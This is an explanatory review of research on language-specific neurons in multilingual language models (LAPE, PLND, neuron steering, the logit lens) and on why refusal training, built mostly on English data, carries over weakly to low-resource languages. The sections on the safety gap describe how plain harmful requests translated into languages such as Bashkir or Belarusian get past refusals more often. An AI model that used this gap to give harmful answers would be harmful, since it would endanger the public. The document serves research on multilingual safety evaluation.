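# Language-specific neurons in multilingual language models and differences in safety behaviour across languages

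## Neurons, refusal training and low-resource languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages, and it uses the same weights to answer questions in all of them. Researchers have found small units in these models, which they call language-specific neurons, whose activity or removal affects one language or a few much more than the others. They have also found that many multilingual models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English. The two findings come from different experiments, and specialists disagree about how strong the evidence is for each and whether they are related.

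### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a probability for every possible next token from the final vector.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most later work uses. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If layer 2 adds a signal that means roughly "this text is Polish", the signal is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between subtracts it.

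Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and it consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron has a vector of input weights $w$ and a vector of output weights $v$. Given the residual stream vector $x$ (after some rescaling), it computes

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream. The product $w \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The activation function $\sigma$ bends that sum; a common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So the neuron responds to one pattern in the stream and, when the pattern is present, adds a fixed vector in proportion.

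In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count about 352,000 feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version. Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The output vectors of different neurons therefore have to overlap, which is a reason to be cautious about assigning each neuron a single function.

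Most recent open models use a slightly more complicated neuron with a gate. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built on the most popular version, SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it one neuron at a time. The neuron now has two sets of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and its activation is a product:

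$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. If the gate sum is 2, Swish gives about 1.76. Multiplying this by a second sum of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and the neuron adds its output vector. If the second sum is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts that vector. For a gate sum of −1, Swish gives about −0.27, so the neuron still has a small effect.

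This affects what "active" means in studies of language neurons. Tang and colleagues use a reasonable convention, calling a neuron active when the value after the activation function exceeds zero. In a gated model that value comes from the gate alone, so a neuron can be "active" on Chinese text while subtracting its vector, and "inactive" on French text while still contributing a little.

Recording which neurons are active on French text shows only a correlation. To test whether the model depends on those neurons, researchers ablate them, which means switching them off, usually by setting their outputs to zero, and see what gets worse. Some prefer mean-patching, which replaces a neuron's output with its average over other inputs. They worry that some neurons' outputs are almost never near zero, so a zero would be abnormal and might itself cause part of the damage.

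"Gets worse" usually means that perplexity rises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and at 1/20 its perplexity would be 20. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Comparing raw perplexity between Japanese and Spanish means little, because models split the two languages into tokens of different sizes, so the useful measure is the change within each language. If switching off a set of neurons raises French perplexity sharply and barely changes Vietnamese perplexity, the set counts as specific to French.

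### How a model learns to refuse

After its first stage of training, a language model continues any text, including harmful text, so developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. One widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) applied to refusals in 12 European languages. Its dataset has over 4,000 training items per language, covering 14 categories of crime. Each item contains a harmful request and two answers, a "chosen" one that refuses and a "rejected" one that complies. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. Unlike some other methods, DPO does not require first training a separate model to score answers.

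If every pair is in English, the procedure rewards refusals of English requests and contains no general instruction to refuse. Any refusal in Latvian then has to carry over through whatever the two languages share inside the model. How much carries over has to be measured, and it determines how much the language of the training data matters.

Most public safety data is in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 113 were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, one each was only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French, and the other 16 combined English with at least one other language. These counts are only indirect evidence about training, because 112 of the datasets were made for evaluation, just six consist of good example conversations made for training, and companies keep much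 of their own safety data private. Published safety research also favours English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found a significant gap in work on other languages, including languages often considered high-resource.

The imbalance persists for several reasons. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that aligning each language separately is costly and often impractical. Researchers also reuse existing data. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, which are mostly in English. Building a set of refusal pairs also requires tools that work in the target language. The 12-language dataset needed a machine translator, models able to write fluent requests and answers, a language identifier and two automatic safety classifiers. All of these are readily available for Italian,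 but several are poor or missing for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Safety data is therefore hardest to create for the languages that have the least of it.

### What "low-resource" means

Languages are usually classed as low- or high-resource using the scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each has. Labelled datasets are texts to which people have added translations, grammatical tags or similar information. The paper used the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and counted labelled datasets from their entries in two large catalogues. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) gives the classes of several languages that recur in the safety studies.

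| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plenty of both kinds | 7 | 2.5 billion | English |
| 4 | Plenty of text, fewer labelled datasets | 18 | 1.6 billion | Polish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Thai, Belarusian |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Yoruba |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Tajik, Bashkir |
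| 0 | Virtually nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |

A language can have more speakers than another and still have a lower resource level. Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, Benin and Togo, has roughly 47 million speakers and Polish has 40 million, but Yoruba is two resource classes lower. Tajik, with 8.4 million speakers, is in class 1, while Belarusian, with 5.1 million, is in class 3. Joshi and colleagues open with a starker contrast between two national languages. One has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other has 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Finnish as an example of a language that has few speakers but is not low-resource.

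The classes still match the available resources fairly well. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) compared a 2022 revision of them with the number of resources on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and found that the median rose considerably from each class to the next. English was an outlier even within class 5. But the classes describe public resources, so they are only a proxy for how much data in a language, such as Tajik, a company used to train a particular model. That amount presumably drives the model's behaviour, and outsiders can seldom see it.

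Studies use the term "low-resource" differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues put Polish and Czech in their low-resource group, which makes sense in a comparison among European languages, while Ivanova uses the term for Bashkir and Tajik. Results for "low-resource languages" in the two studies may therefore concern different kinds of language, so it is safer to go by the individual language and its class.

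### Refusals, harmful answers and noise

A model may respond to a harmful request by refusing, by giving a harmful answer, or by doing neither. In the third case it might repeat the question, change the subject or produce text that no speaker of the language could follow. Such responses are rare enough to ignore in English but can be common in a language the model handles badly. When they are common, the compliance rate (the share of harmful requests the model does not refuse) is well above the harmful-response rate (the share that get an answer judged harmful).

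Take an imaginary model and 100 harmful requests, which a tester submits first in English and then in translation into a class 1 language.

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Irrelevant or unintelligible | Compliance rate | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 4% |
| Class 1 language | 40 | 25 | 35 | 60% | 25% |

The gap between the languages is 55 percentage points when measured by compliance and 21 when measured by harmful responses. If the developer adds more text in the class 1 language, the next version might refuse 50 of the requests, answer 45 harmfully and produce noise for 5. Compliance would fall from 60% to 50%, which looks like progress, but the harmful-response rate would rise from 25% to 45% because the model would have become somewhat better at refusing and much better at the language.

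Compliance and harmful-response rates can also differ in real measurements. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an automatic classifier that judges refusal and harmfulness separately. In Belarusian the compliance rate was 0.24 and the harmful-response rate 0.16, so about a third of the non-refusals were not harmful. The term "attack success rate" adds to the confusion. Krasnodębska and colleagues define it as the proportion of harmful responses to harmful requests, which is the harmful-response rate, and the "attack" may be just a plain request in another language.

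The compliance rate shows whether a model's refusal behaviour was triggered, because a garbled answer is still a failure to refuse. The harmful-response rate is a better measure of the danger to the public.

### Three disputes

The first dispute is over whether a model's ability in a given language depends mainly on a small subset of its neurons. Tang and colleagues argue that it does. They identify these neurons using language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that is low when a neuron fires mainly for one or two languages. Other researchers think that most of the processing is shared between languages, or is too spread out for any small set of neurons to account for it.

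The second question, about behaviour, is whether the cross-lingual safety gap (the difference in compliance or harmful-response rate between a language and English) is real, and how large it is. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that safety guarantees remain significantly weaker in low-resource languages. According to the review, translated English benchmarks also represent culturally rooted harms poorly, and many low-resource languages, especially African ones, have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other regions. Poor benchmarks can hide a gap as well as exaggerate one.

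The third dispute is about what causes the safety gap between languages, assuming there is one. One explanation is that the model has a single refusal mechanism for all languages, which requests in some languages fail to trigger. The best-known candidate for this mechanism is a "refusal direction" in the residual stream. The other explanation is that the model has safety features tied to particular languages, which are strong in English and weak or absent elsewhere. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in its target languages are only weakly connected, inside the model, to the patterns associated with safety in English. This result fits both explanations equally well, and the paper describes its evidence as correlational.

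The first dispute is separate from the other two, because a language can have its own neurons without having its own safety behaviour. In a hypothetical model, Yoruba neurons in the early layers might convert Yoruba text into an internal form common to all languages, and Yoruba neurons in the last layers might convert the result back. If the model decides whether to refuse in between, using the common form, it could have thousands of Yoruba neurons and refuse exactly as often in Yoruba as in English. A model could also have a safety gap with no language-specific neurons for LAPE to detect, if it had seen so little Yoruba that a harmful request produced only a weak version of the signal that the same request produces in English.

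Published work partly addresses the first of these possibilities. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in models that had not yet gone through instruction tuning or training on human preferences, the stages in which developers normally teach refusal. Their main test was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which does not measure how often a model refuses. Connecting the neurons with the safety gap would require switching them off in a model that does refuse and counting the refusals.

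## The case that a few neurons carry each language

The idea that a small set of neurons carries each language comes from three 2024 papers. Tang and colleagues looked for neurons that fire mostly on one or two languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*) looked for units whose removal changes what a layer produces. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (*On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*) looked for units whose output tells languages apart. Each team then switched its selected units off or forced them on, and got large effects by changing 1% of the model or less. The best argument for the idea is probably that three quite different searches all produced such effects.

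### How LAPE scores a neuron

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. For every neuron they recorded how often its activation was above zero, which gives a firing probability $p_k$ for each language $k$. They then divided each probability by the neuron's total across languages, so that the results add up to 1, and took the entropy:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

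Entropy is high when a neuron fires about equally often in all languages and low when a few languages account for most of the firing. The main experiments used seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its probabilities add up to 0.72, so Chinese has a share of 0.833 and each other language has 0.028. Chinese contributes 0.15 to the entropy and the other six together contribute 0.60, for a score of 0.75 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). A neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages gets the maximum score, ln 7 = 1.95, and one that fires in a single language gets zero. If the neuron in the example also fired on 60% of Japanese tokens, it would score 1.03, which is still fairly low.

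The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. But dividing by the total removes information about how active a neuron is. A neuron that fires on only 0.6% of Chinese tokens and 0.02% of the others also scores 0.75. Tang and colleagues therefore added an activity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 the threshold was 0.515, so a neuron counts as Chinese only if it fires on more than 51.5% of Chinese tokens. This rules out the rarely active neuron but keeps the first one in the example.

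LAPE's formula makes it miss neurons that distinguish a language by not firing in it. For example, a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in six languages and never in Chinese distinguishes Chinese from the other six, but LAPE discards it because its score is ln 6 = 1.79, close to the maximum. Kojima and colleagues found that neurons of roughly this kind matter a good deal for controlling the output language.

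### Where the neurons are

In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selects about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 count as English, while the other languages each have between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). The counts for all the languages add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two writing systems share.

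The low English count seems odd, since English made up 89.7% of the training text. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The scoring method alone could also produce this result. If the model handles other languages partly through English, its English neurons fire on text in every language, and LAPE classifies them as general-purpose.

The model has 80 layers, and its language-specific neurons are concentrated near the bottom and top. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. To explain this, Tang and colleagues propose that the bottom layers map each language into a shared representation and the top layers map the result back into that language's vocabulary. They checked this by comparing the model's internal representations of the same questions in different languages.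 The similarity rose quickly in the bottom layers, peaked, and fell towards the top, the reverse of the neuron counts. Their layer-by-layer figures also show that the last two layers hold 18% of the Chinese neurons and 16% of the Japanese ones but only 8% of the French ones, which fits the explanation if those layers deal with choosing written characters.

This pattern does not always appear. The 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, has only ten language-specific neurons in its first ten layers, and nearly all the rest are near the end. Kojima and colleagues, using their own method, did find language-specific neurons at both ends of smaller BLOOM models. The location of the neurons therefore seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the method used to find them.

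### Switching them off

For their main evidence, Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero at a time and used perplexity to measure how much worse the model predicted text in each language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, removing a language's neurons mostly hurt predictions in that language and had negligible effects on most others. Chinese and Japanese were the main exception, since removing either language's neurons affected both. Similar patterns appeared in BLOOM, Mistral, OPT and Phi-2, which come from different developers.

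Comparisons with other selection rules make this result more convincing. When Tang and colleagues selected neurons by average activation instead of firing probability, the damage spread between languages, for example from Indonesian to Spanish. Choosing neurons that fire more than 95% of the time gave no clear pattern. Neither did choosing weights by how differently they changed when the model was trained further in different languages. So not every plausible rule for picking 1% of the model produces this selectivity.

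However, Tang and colleagues chose the 1% cutoff. LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons because that is 1% of the model's 2.29 million, and it would have selected the same share however specialised the neurons were. When they varied the cutoff between 0 and 10% for French, French perplexity rose significantly, while perplexity in the other languages, apart from Spanish, changed relatively little. This suggests that the ranking stays informative well beyond the lowest 1%, but it also means that the count of 6,082 French neurons is not an estimate of how many neurons French needs.

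Perplexity is also a fairly easy test, since the model always sees the correct preceding text. For a harder test, Tang and colleagues had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages with each set of neurons removed, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model scored from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese. The table gives the change in points after each removal.

| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
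|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

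Every language scores lowest when its own neurons are removed, which supports the claim. But the selectivity is much weaker than in the perplexity matrix. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as removing the French neurons does (2.50). Selectivity is weak even between languages less closely related than French and Spanish. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the Vietnamese score by only 0.96.

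Removing a language's own neurons lowers its score by 1.39 points on average, while removing another language's neurons lowers it by 0.63. Noise is unlikely to explain the damage to other languages, because removing random neurons changed no score by more than 0.26, and 25 of the 30 cross-language drops are larger than that. The two tests may differ because errors accumulate when a model continues from its own damaged text, so a small effect on each word becomes a large effect on a paragraph.

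It is also unclear what the model loses. Tang and colleagues deactivated LLaMA-2 70B's Simplified Chinese neurons and print one of its answers, to a question about standing on top of Mount Everest. The answer opens with a correct Chinese sentence in Traditional characters, repeats it in English, and then mixes Latin letters into Chinese words. This is only one example, but in it the model could evidently still form a Chinese sentence and had trouble writing it in the right script.

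Removing these neurons shows that the model depends on them, but not that they do most of the language processing. About a fifth of the neurons' language assignments in LLaMA-2 70B are in the second layer, and removing neurons there changes the input to the 78 layers above. Removing a small set of neurons that early could severely impair the model's performance in a language even if the whole model took part in processing it.

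### Finding units by their effect

A neuron can fire constantly and still contribute very little, if its output vector is short. The method of Zhao and colleagues, parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), avoids this problem by measuring the contribution directly. They use "neuron" for any single row or column of a weight matrix, in the attention part of a layer as well as the feed-forward part, so "unit" is a better word for what they count. The importance of a unit $N$ for a document $c$ is

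$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $T(h)$ is the stream leaving it, and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is the stream leaving it when the unit's weights are zero. A unit belongs to French if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in a French collection. The "parallel" in the name refers to a shortcut that computes the importance of many units at once.

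Zhao and colleagues deactivated about 0.13% of the units in Vicuna and Mistral, two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each, and had them summarise news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Deactivating the same number of randomly chosen units made no difference.

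This shows that the units are necessary to the models, but the definition doesn't compare languages. A unit that matters for every document in every language would count as both a French unit and a Chinese one. Zhao and colleagues found some overlap with English, but they argue from additional experiments that the overlapping units are not general-purpose.

The same researchers propose that a model works in three stages. The first layers understand the question, the middle layers solve the task, and the last layers generate an answer in the original language. They suggest that in the middle stage the model uses attention to reason in English and the feed-forward part to draw on multilingual knowledge. To test this, they removed language-specific neurons from one stage at a time and compared how much performance fell in English with the average fall in other languages.

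In the first stage, removing units clearly hurt the other languages more than English. On a reading-comprehension test, removing them from the understanding layers lowered Vicuna's score by 0.5 points in English and 7.9 in the other languages, and Mistral's by 0.9 and 7.4. Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between the stages by tuning on the Chinese part of the same test, so this result is a little less independent than it looks. Removing units from the task-solving layers lowered Vicuna's score by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 in the other languages, and Mistral's by 3.9 and 8.7.

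Zhao and colleagues take the damage to English as evidence that the model solves tasks in English. That may be right, but units whose removal hurts English as much as other languages are hardly specific to those other languages. Most of the damage to English seems to come from removing attention units. On a test of common-sense knowledge, removing only the attention units in Vicuna's middle layers lowered scores by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in other languages, while removing only the feed-forward units lowered them by 0.3 and 2.0. Feed-forward neurons therefore look reasonably language-specific even in the middle layers, though removing them there has a modest effect.

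In their last experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the selected units instead of removing them. They took a Mistral model that had not been instruction-tuned and trained it on 400 further documents in one language, changing only that language's units. Average scores over four tasks rose by 2.2 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in Thai, 1.7 in Arabic and 1.8 in Swahili, while training the same number of random units gave no improvement. Training the selected units is therefore a good way to improve a model's performance in a language. But English scores also rose, by an average of 3.5 points across the four trained models, without any English training text. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a clear division of labour between languages. If anything, it suggests that the languages share units, since English gained more than any of the trained languages.

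### Forcing the output language

Kojima and colleagues selected neurons by how well each one detects a language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. They then measured how well that average separates, for example, the German texts from the rest, using average precision, which is close to 1 if the German texts have the highest values. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose output is reliably low on German. They also count more things as neurons than Tang and colleagues do. Their total for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 is 1.36 million, nearly four times the number of feed-forward neurons. In XGLM, a small multilingual model, any two languages shared fewer than 5% of their selected neurons.

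They then fixed the outputs of the 2,000 neurons at their typical values for the target language and let the model write without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a small version of BLOOM. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it rose only from 15% to 36%, and French rose from 2% to 7%. The low-output neurons were essential in some cases. For Chinese in BLOOM, fixing only the high-output neurons produced Chinese 1% of the time, compared with 89% when only the low-output ones were fixed.

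Some of this text was in the right language but otherwise poor. One Spanish sample from XGLM only repeated the names of South American countries. When the team asked models to translate "into a target language" without naming one, forcing German neurons tended to make XGLM print the word "Deutsch". LLaMA-2 did much better. Its share of German answers rose from 0% to 66%, and its score for overlap with a reference translation rose from 2.6 to 17.7.

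LLaMA-2 tends to answer in English when the question is in another language, and Tang and colleagues used steering to reduce this. Raising the target language's neurons to their average activation increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Their claim of a "remarkable" improvement in the quality of the answers seems too strong, because only the Spanish gain, 0.51 points, is clearly larger than the changes from removing random neurons, and the Vietnamese answers got slightly worse.

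An explicit instruction to use one language usually overrides the forced neurons of another. When Kojima and colleagues told LLaMA-2 to translate into German, forcing its French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese neurons switched the language of at most 3% of the answers. Chinese and Japanese were again the exception, as forcing Chinese neurons during translation into Japanese produced Chinese 96% of the time.

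This matters because people mostly use instruction-tuned models and often say which language they want. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Kojima and colleagues' method under those conditions, with four models, six languages and two tasks. They report that it reduced answers in the wrong language by an average of 0.83%. The plain average of the 48 results in their table is a reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, in Japanese, and wrong-language answers increased in 13 of the 48 cases. The intervention usually raised the probability of words in the target language, but not enough to make them the model's most likely output. It also changed the content of many answers, so the neurons evidently affect more than the choice of language.

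### Steering in 2026

More recent results are more favourable to the case for language neurons, although a simpler method does slightly better. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, answer in 32 languages. The score combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance to the question. One method used LAPE neurons. Another, difference-in-means steering, takes the average residual stream on text in the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and adds the resulting vector to the stream while the model generates its answer. The baseline was a prompt that simply asked the model to respond in the target language.

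| Target language | LAPE neurons | Difference in means | Request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.5 | 96.4 | 66.8 |
| Chinese | 96.2 | 97.6 | 60.4 |
| Hindi | 93.2 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| Swahili | 52.7 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Kazakh | 28.7 | 42.1 | 63.7 |
| Georgian | 27.4 | 32.9 | 80.3 |
| Maltese | 20.8 | 15.6 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 7.6 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 80.1 | 84.5 | 67.7 |

An average of 80.1 is a strong result for neurons chosen by a score as simple as LAPE, and very different from what Xie and colleagues found. However, the baseline is somewhat suspect. Its score of 7.1 for English is hard to believe, because the model normally answers in English without being told to.

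The Georgian row fits least well with the idea that a few neurons carry each language. The model answers quite well in Georgian when asked to, but activating the neurons that LAPE selects for Georgian doesn't make it do so. Difference-in-means steering also fails for Georgian, so the problem may lie with steering in general or with the averages that both methods use.

Other researchers have changed how neurons are edited or have worked with units other than neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses the source language's neurons by mean-patching while activating the target's. *LangFIR* (2026) steers with sparse autoencoder features, the directions into which a separately trained network splits a model's internal state, and needs text in only one language to find them. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue for using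 such features because, they say, a single neuron often mixes language with topic and style, so editing it has side effects. They report that their method, Neural FOXP2, makes Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. Their preprint is weak evidence for now, because it says only that the method "is expected to" achieve the main improvement, and its results table lacks the LAPE comparison announced in the caption.

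Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, write the steering methods in a common form, which makes it easier to see what steering can prove. Both neuron steering and difference-in-means steering add a vector $\kappa z$ to the model's internal state, where $\kappa$ sets the strength. In neuron steering, at most 5% of the entries of $z$ are non-zero. Their own method computes the smallest shift that moves the state into the region a simple classifier assigns to the target language, and makes no change if the state is already there. On most of the eight models they tested, it did at least as well as difference-in-means steering and needed much less tuning.

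Both of these alternatives can switch the language without singling out a few neurons. Michaelov and colleagues also justify editing only a few neurons on practical grounds, since large shifts can push a model into states it never normally reaches and degrade its text. That reason would apply equally if information about the language were spread over the whole model. Successful steering therefore shows that a small set of neurons is enough to push the output towards French, but not how many neurons the model uses when it writes French on its own.

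## The case that most processing is shared or spread out

LAPE finds few French neurons in the dozens of middle layers that French text passes through. Researchers who doubt that a few neurons are responsible for each language have mostly studied these layers, and they make two arguments that at first seem to conflict. The first is that the middle layers process every language in a common form, so little of the processing there is specific to one language. The second is that every layer contains information about the language of the text, which would make that information too spread out for a small set of neurons to hold.

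### Reading the middle layers

A language model normally turns only its last internal state into words. It multiplies the final residual stream vector $h$ by a matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$z = Uh, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The residual stream vector has the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the model's output matrix at an intermediate layer, such as layer 40 of 80. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the next word that the model would predict if the remaining layers changed nothing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020.

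Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to three sizes of LLaMA-2. In their best-known example, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" without a translation. The intermediate layers give "flower", although the prompt contains no English, and the last layer correctly ranks "花" first.

To repeat this on a larger scale, they needed words that clearly belonged to one language. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, plus smaller sets of German, French and Russian words, and dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English equivalent. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, and fill a gap in a sentence. When they translated into Chinese or filled gaps in Chinese sentences, neither the Chinese word nor the English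 one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability overtook it later and rose sharply in the last five layers.

The English phase was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and in Chinese the correct word then became more probable at the same time as the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that how the model splits words into tokens affects this. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If they are right, the English phase should be strongest in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens, which include most low-resource languages.

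### Translation or concepts

Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages. The more obvious explanation is that the model translates the question into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

Their main reason comes from a measure they call token energy, which captures how closely an internal state lines up with the output vocabulary as a whole. A typical token's own vector scores 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the internal states scored about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. So while the lens showed "flower", much of the state pointed in directions that have little effect on any word's score.

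An invented example, adapted from their three-dimensional sketch, shows how a state can look English without being English. Suppose that internal states have only three numbers, that the vector for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and that the vector for "花" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The first number separates the two languages, the second tracks the concept, and no word uses the third. A middle-layer state of (0, 15, 20) gives "flower" a score of 12 and "花" a score of 9, which makes "flower" about 20 times as probable. But the state's first number is zero, so it favours neither language, and "flower" scores higher only because its vector has more of the concept in it. The third number, 20, could mean "answer in Chinese", but the lens would not show this because both words have a zero there. If the last layers then rotate the state to (20, 15, 0), "花" scores 25 and "flower" scores 0.

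Low token energy makes this account plausible but does not rule out translation through English. The two accounts predict different behaviour for distinctions that English lacks. French, for example, has "fleuve" for a river that reaches the sea and "rivière" for one that joins another river. A model that went through the word "river" would tend to confuse them, while a model that used concepts could distinguish them. The single-word tasks can't test this because every word in them has an obvious English equivalent.

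In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) lean towards the translation account. They had four open models each write 720 sentences across Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. In two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, articles and prepositions rarely did. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not.

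The Mandarin results are the clearest, because Dutch and English share some spellings, such as "water", and the lens cannot distinguish between the two languages for those words. In Mandarin, the share of words with an English phase was 71% for Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama and 41% for Aya. Aya had the lowest share, and its training covered 23 languages, the most of the four models. "Thinking in English" therefore describes some models much better than others. Because the measure relies on the lens, it would also count a concept as English if the concept merely lay nearer to the English word.

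Steering provides evidence that does not depend on the lens. Schut and colleagues computed vectors for 72 topic words from example sentences in each of five languages, and added them to a model's internal state to make it mention the topic. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language for which a vector was available. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages would work about equally well. That seems right, but the result counts only against a space that favours no language. A concept space that leans towards English would produce the same result. The result might also arise because these models have seen far more English, which could make their English vectors less noisy.

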